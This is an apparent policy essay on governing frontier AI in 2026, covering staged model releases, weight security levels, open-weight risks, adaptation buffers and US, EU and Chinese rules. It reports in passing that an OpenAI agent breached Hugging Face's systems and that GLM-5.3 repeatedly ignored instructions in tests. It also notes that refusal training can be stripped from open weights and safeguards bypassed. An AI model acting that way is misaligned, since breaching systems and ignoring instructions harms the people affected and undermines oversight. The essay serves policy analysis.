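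The plan works only if it binds every company near the frontier. Amodei accepts this, and argues that one company's defection could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. Foreign developers are a harder problem, because a two-month delay would use up half of a four-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, tighter security and action against distillation. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. The measured lags support Lifland's comparison, but the lag studies do not show whether safety needs months or years, which is the main disagreement.

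Congress has passed none of this. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

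### What restricting Mythos Preview bought

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that under Project Glasswing, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations could use the model to search their own products for flaws. According to mythos.one, a personal site that compiles Anthropic's statements, there were more than 40 further participants, and their usage credits were worth $100 million.

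On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The participants therefore had a model of this class for 63 days before attackers could buy even a filtered one. People can try to trick the filter, but every attempt runs on hardware that Anthropic or its partners control, so the company can close accounts and tighten the rules.

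Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, the participants learned in part which flaws an attacker could turn into a working break-in, and so which to fix first. The thousands of flaws would also be less impressive than they seem, because earlier tools might have found many of them.

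Other developers' progress limits how much a delay can achieve. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity, which implied that a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the model scored higher than Fable 5 on the general index that Raschka used. That score doesn't establish that Kimi matches Mythos Preview at hacking, where Mythos Preview's jump was unusually large. AISI had warned that its range might not apply to such jumps.

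The more immediate limit came from another closed developer, OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5, another large jump in cybersecurity, in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Holding back a model achieves little once a competitor sells something similar. Staged access would be more effective if all the leading developers had to follow the same schedule, which is feasible with four companies but very difficult with forty.

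Anthropic also decided who got the head start, and no public authority heard appeals from those left out. The participants write software that billions of people use, so their fixes protect people far beyond their own staff. But a hospital running old equipment from a supplier outside the project gained nothing until that supplier found its own flaws. Any fix also protects only the customers who install it.

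### How well developers can guard the weights

Someone who steals the weights can skip the waiting period and remove the filter. The theft could take minutes on a fast connection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, each based on the attackers it should stop.

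| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
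| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. A government that can steal a model for $10 million avoids paying for a training run that may cost billions, and it can run the model in secret if it has the chips.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups and most corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is close to SL3, without full protection against insiders. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A service that writes a million tokens a second sends out about 4 megabytes a second. At that rate a thief would need four and a half days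 to remove K3's 1.56 terabytes, which gives security staff a far better chance of noticing than a quick theft would.

Stanton reports that Anthropic has since postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei describes this as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Still, given the delay, Anthropic probably does not consider its present defences good enough for that model. It is hard to place any developer on RAND's scale with confidence, because most public information about developers' security comes from the developers themselves. Resident evaluators could check it, but they would also give attackers more insiders they might bribe.

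### What outsiders learn late

Regulators who depend on a few companies see mostly what those companies choose to report. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack requires an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group. They learned of the attack from Anthropic's public disclosure, and outsiders could not have found it by testing any model on sale.

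VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely. Amodei confirmed part of that reporting. Rules that apply only at release don't cover such models, which a company can still use for its own research. SB 53 covers internal use, but the company writes its own assessment. Amodei's proposals would put independent evaluators inside the company and let the government stop internal use.

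If a developer released a model during the waiting period, customers and outside researchers could also examine it before it sped up the developer's own work, which would reverse the usual order. The developer could still withhold the model until the period ended, so the rule would work better if it also required giving outside testers access during that time.

### Power in few hands

Korinek and Vipra consider what would happen if AI could do any cognitive work. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and the companies that controlled it would gain unprecedented political and social power as well as money. Korinek and Vipra call the scenario speculative but worth preparing for, and see competition policy as a way to both check that power and keep prices down.

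Counting developers understates the concentration, because the same large companies own stakes in several of them and supply them all. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral, and Alphabet and Amazon as investors in both Anthropic and Hugging Face. In February 2024, an analyst estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. This information is old, but Google still sells computing to Anthropic while competing with it. Four developers that inspectors visit may have overlapping owners and the same chip supplier, and one supplier's decision could affect all of them at once.

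Concentrated industries are also better placed to write their own rules. A few companies can agree on what they want from Congress more easily than thousands can, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for *The New Republic*, criticised Trump for rejecting regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

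### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by burdening smaller competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. He argued that testing and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a company sells a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

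The argument about fixed costs is sound. If compliance costs a developer $50 million a year, that is 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised sales of $81 billion but half the sales of a start-up that sells $100 million.

But the harm to entrants depends on the law's threshold. If the rules applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, the same $50 million would be less than 10% of any covered company's revenue, and the start-up would pay nothing. Most custom models are adaptations of someone else's, and the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts a model as its developer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few businesses would come close to that.

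Sacks had a stronger case in October against a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size costs roughly $14 million, so many well-funded start-ups could cross the threshold within a year or two. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

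Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. It let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess, not to limit which models the government can block. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised changes, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

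In his November essay, Amodei answers parts of both complaints. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. A company trying to use regulation as a shield would hardly ask for either. VandeHei and Allen add safety advocates' usual reply to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them. This justifies some rules for small models, but not making a small company pay for resident evaluators.

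Amodei could sincerely fear the technology and also benefit from the rules. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture. The bill's thresholds, and who gets to change them, will be better evidence of its effect on competitors than anyone's motives.

### Limiting power without adding developers

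Governments could try to make the industry less concentrated, but more developers would mean more sites to inspect and more copies of dangerous weights to protect. Several remedies would instead limit what developers can do, leaving their number roughly the same.

Antitrust law can stop a large company from buying or restricting its competitors, but it has struggled with deals that stop short of a merger. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon and Google later made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai, respectively. Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020 and the appeal is still pending, while a lead in AI models lasts months. Regulators would do better to act early on exclusive contracts for chips and on stakes that companies hold in their competitors. Antitrust law can also hinder safety, because competitors normally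 may not agree to restrict output, and an agreement to slow AI development resembles one to restrict output. A statute requiring the slowdown would remove this legal risk.

Another approach is to treat developers like electricity companies, which must serve all customers on equal terms at prices a regulator approves. In the earlier example of a $5 billion training run, a regulator could let a single developer keep the market and hold its price to $6 per million tokens, which just covers its costs. But the regulator would have to learn the true costs from the developer and set a new price for each model. Regulated companies that earn a fixed return on their investment also have a reason to spend too much. A strict equal-access rule would also have forbidden Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to selected companies first. Any such rule would need an exception for security, and someone other than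 the developer would have to decide when it applied.

Public compute would give universities and auditors their own chips. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. A budget of $140 million could cover a training run at California's threshold on such a cluster, but Anthropic's commitments average about $108 billion a year, mostly for computing, so public money on the scale of CalCompute won't produce a rival to Claude. It could pay for independent testing, which would make regulators less dependent on developers if the law also required developers to give testers access to their closed models.

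Companies can also limit their own power through their governance. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangements in Anthropic's filing to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. That control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The structure protects the directors from shareholders who want faster growth, but gives customers, governments and the public no vote. The trust's powers have no end date, but the company can amend them.

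OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about such promises. Under its original structure, Microsoft's first $1 billion could earn at most 100 times that amount, and OpenAI's non-profit parent would receive the rest. In October 2024 OpenAI committed to becoming a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold only a minority stake. A year earlier the non-profit's board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the employees. An agency with the legal power to block a training run wouldn't need the employees' consent, but it would still need some of them to explain what the model can do.

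## Oversight when capable models are widely available

Resident evaluators, waiting periods and orders to stop a training run all require a government to find the company that holds the weights. Once the weights are published, too many people and companies hold them for a government to find them all. Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online on 27 July 2026, with tools for running the model efficiently. The next day, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's cloud business had already made K3 work on its own chips, and that a platform using Huawei's chips could run it too. If Moonshot had found a serious fault in August, it could have released a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

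### What a release takes away and what it gives

A closed developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten its filters when someone gets round them, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. Published weights retain the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those effects with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. When CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, it cautioned that users can circumvent the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves.

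Users with a copy of a model's weights can run it without sending data to its developer, and nobody else can change it, reprice it or switch it off. During the three-week suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that had built products on it had to wait or switch to another model, while a company running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers would have been unaffected. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, saw an opening for cheaper Chinese models in particular.

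Outsiders can also study an open-weight model directly, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. But the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Krywko that open-weight models are not open source, and without the training data it is hard to rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The House committee worries about this in Chinese models. Customers of closed models know which company to sue if something goes wrong, but they can inspect even less.

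### What testers found in Kimi K3

Four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the British and American testing institutes jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which put the model's hacking ability well below that of the leading closed models. In a 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps when AISI tested it earlier on the same attack. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

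K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. An attacker would have to choose between stronger models that filter requests and a weaker one that doesn't.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that the designers had left on purpose. The institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

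K3 led the open-weight models in cybersecurity for about a month. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that the model still trailed the leading models and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

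### The marginal-risk test

These results show what the models can do, but not how much harm their release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the increase in risk compared with closed models and older technology such as search engines. They broke the assessment into six questions:

1. What exactly is the threat, and who would carry it out?
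2. How large is the risk already, without open models?
3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How hard would it be to defend against the addition?
6. What has the analysis assumed, and what remains uncertain?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models," a paper from early 2024, found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps needed to assess the added risk from open models, usually the comparison with what people could already do. The evidence of added risk was strongest for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce. The paper found little sign of added risk from automated hacking, since attackers already had software that searched for flaws and defenders could use the same tools.

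The evidence on hacking has changed a good deal since then. The House committee reports that in September 2026 an American frontier developer found GLM-5.3 about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system). The developer competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and the comparison covers only one skill. Still, the finding suggests that GLM-5.3 adds much more to what attackers can do than anything available in 2024.

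The committee also describes an attack in late September and early October in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence that open-weight models are being used in serious crime, but it would count as marginal risk only if the attacker couldn't have managed with older tools or a closed model. It also matters whether the attacker ran the weights privately or used DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could have closed the account.

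Question two is difficult to apply because each release changes what people already have. On the institutes' set of 41 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and K3 scored 32%, so K3 added eight points to what anyone could already download. A regulator that compared each new model only with the last one could approve a series of small steps and end up allowing a model it would have refused if the whole increase had come at once. If it instead compared each one with the models available on a fixed date, such as January 2026, it would eventually block models that add nothing to what attackers already have, which would inconvenience only honest users. I don't think there is a clean solution. The best time to apply the test is probably when a model would be clearly ahead of every other open one, as GLM-5.3 was in August.

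### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner notes that a given AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Regulators concerned with the most capable models can focus on the few companies that make them. But if they are concerned with a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, they have to restrict more people every year.

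Toner calls the period before a new capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. During it, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen this period by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps novices.

Mythos Preview gives a case with dates. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. If GLM-5.3 really did match it at building exploits, the buffer for that skill ended around 28 August, when the two weeks of safety work were up, or 143 days later. But defenders could not use all of those days to look for flaws, because a flaw they find on the last day is still open the next morning. Suppose a software maker takes 30 days to write a fix and its customers take another 60 to install it. If B is the length of the buffer and r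 the time a repair takes, then

usable time = B − r = 143 − 90 = 53 days

| When attackers can download an equivalent | Buffer | Time left for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August, if Z.ai had published at once | 129 days | 39 days |
| 28 August, after Z.ai's delay | 143 days | 53 days |
| 7 November, at a seven-month lag | 214 days | 124 days |

Z.ai's delay lengthened the buffer by 11% but gave defenders over a third more usable time. Cutting a day from the repair time adds as much usable time as extending the buffer by a day, and it doesn't require a Chinese company's cooperation. But a hospital that takes six months to install a fix has no usable time in the first two rows and about four days in the third.

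The buffer may not have ended in August for every kind of attack, because a model can be very good at writing exploits and much worse at carrying out a long attack. Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models from six or seven months earlier on a broader index of hacking ability, which would put it level with models that predate Mythos Preview.

Defenses take far longer to put in place in biology. Toner suggests vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could start within months, but the vaccines would take years, which is longer than any measured lag between the leading models and widely available ones. She thought in 2025 that the buffer before widely available models could help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

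### Withholding capability or preparing for it

Toner was responding to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang advocate nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. She describes their strategy as tracking where advanced chips go, guarding weights against theft, and building safeguards into models. She accepts most of their reasoning, agreeing that bad actors exist, that some would attempt attacks, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions of people.

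The case for oversight before release is stronger because releasing weights is irreversible. A government can later allow a release that it was too cautious about, but it cannot reverse one that it was wrong to permit. For now, the strongest open weights also come from a handful of developers, so governments have few decisions to influence. Some defences also take a long time to put in place, however hard people work on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

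Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. In their view, nonproliferation works only if nobody leaks, steals or reproduces a model, and a society that relies on it has no other defence if it fails. It also concentrates the technology in a few companies, which makes those companies' failures more dangerous. Resilience helps against stolen weights, closed models that users trick into causing harm, and attackers who don't use AI at all.

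Nuclear nonproliferation has required measures including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Those measures were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent that stays scarce. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues add that limiting the spread of AI blocks useful applications along with harmful ones and gets harder as developers multiply. They sort the alternatives into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against ransomware, these could be, respectively, prosecuting the gangs, patching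 software and keeping good backups.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want open releases delayed by a year or two, which she would support. They still disagree about what to do when the buffer is too short, and I think the answer depends on the threat. Software makers can fix flaws in weeks, so a few months' delay before wide release is reasonable for hacking capabilities. Defenses against pathogens take years to develop and the worst outcome is much worse, so the case for leaving the dangerous knowledge out of open models, for as long as that works, is stronger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

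Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be enough, and she is not optimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't apply her argument to the danger of losing control of AI systems, because societies have long experience of adapting to misuse of new tools but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

### Where rules can still apply

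Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a host to run it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that cloud companies serving models can observe what customers ask, who they are, where requests come from and how their behaviour changes. The paper is about distillation, but the same signals would reveal someone planning attacks. However, cloud companies promise to limit how closely they look, and Amazon guarantees that it won't share customers' inputs and outputs with any model's developer. A law could require hosts to check for serious misuse themselves, as banks check for money laundering.

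That would miss anyone who can run a model without a host. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte each, they would take up 160 gigabytes, a tenth the size of K3. Meta's open model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktops, so GLM-5.3 should fit on one. GLM-5.3, the most capable hacking model that anyone could download this summer, was therefore also one of the easier ones to run without being noticed.

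Governments can also put duties on the companies that build products with a model. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans can be held responsible for its decisions regardless of who trained the model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product, among the House report's recommendations. Such duties work on companies that regulators can find and that have a reputation to protect, but they do nothing about criminals.

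Testing has to happen before the weights are public, because the release can't be undone. Z.ai evaluated GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners during a two-week delay before publishing the weights. Such tests should include removing the safeguards and measuring what the model can then do, since someone will remove them after release. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework now covers some closed frontier models but no open ones. If only one kind can be covered, it should be open models, because a closed developer can still fix its mistakes after release.

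Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model, open or closed and from any country, into the American market if it passes tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks before and after deployment. If a Chinese developer refused to take part, anyone could still download its weights, but American hosts couldn't sell access to them, so the developer would lose most of its paying American users. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes further by combining testing and standards with restrictions on Chinese models.

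Defenders can use the weights too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent breached its systems, and that Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Delangue's claim may hold for companies like Hugging Face, whose engineers can deploy a model overnight, but not for most hospitals, which lack such engineers.

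### Washington and the Chinese models

American policy has focused more on who made a model and how than on what it can do. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum accusing foreign companies, mostly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It previewed help for American developers and measures against those responsible. A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such distillation.

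Distillation is harder to detect than to forbid. CNAS notes that a distiller can spread its requests over OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only some of them, and that privacy promises and legal limits keep the companies from sharing what they see. By October Anthropic, acting alone, had stopped customers from editing past conversations to extract reasoning, charged for some malicious requests and banned tens of thousands of accounts (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. It asked other providers to follow, since distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service.

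Proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States are older than K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials considered a security advisory, supply-chain rules and an order making hosts liable for breaches. They also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these measures. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

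K3 revived the idea within days. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the next day. Kratsios also praised open models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to punish covert copying without restricting open weights in general. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying", according to DW.

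American industry mostly sided with openness. Caixin Global (2026) reports that an open letter of 24 July, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, called for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Its signatories grew from 25 organisations to 132 within days, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies separately opposed sanctions. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* quotes a letter from the Little Tech Association, a start-up group, warning that denying start-ups these models would "entrench incumbents". David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. Anthropic did not sign Huang's letter, but CFR quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The signatories had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone and the start-ups wanted cheap models.

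By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Listing them might have achieved less than either side assumed, because the list restricts supplying a company and does little to stop people from downloading models it has already published. Z.ai is already on the list, and its GLM-5.2 was one of the two models that drove up Vercel customers' spending on open weights in July.

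Two bills in Congress would limit which AI models the government can use, though neither was law in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would keep ten named companies' models out of the Defense Department, along with models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Zhou explains that both could affect American software companies that build on Chinese weights. The rule on derived models would be hard to apply because many companies don't know which models theirs were derived from, and training on a Chinese model's answers leaves little evidence in the new weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a third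 bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On 20 November the House committee and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation, in which they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Their chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. They say models are harder to trace than radios, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. Their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing them systematically and building American alternatives.

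The Huawei comparison works for hidden dependence, but less well for control. Huawei could service its equipment after selling it, whereas Moonshot has no access to a copy of K3 on an American server. The chairmen's stronger point is that the next version may not be free. Licences have tightened, and the chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. American companies do have alternatives in Meta's Muse Spark Open, Amazon's Ergo and Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

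### European and Chinese rules

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, design and instructions for use under a free licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

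K3 probably falls outside the exemption on both counts. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so with 104 billion active parameters K3 would cross the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk at

10^25 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

which is little text by current standards. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separately, as K3's does. DeepSeek's permissive licence would qualify, but its largest models may well cross the compute threshold. So the exemption mainly helps smaller models, which is sensible. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. With published weights, that could clear the model from European hosts but not from anyone's disk.

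China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall technology that is already public. Even with simpler licensing, the commerce ministry could object before a developer publishes its next model, the only point at which either Beijing or Washington could keep the weights from spreading.
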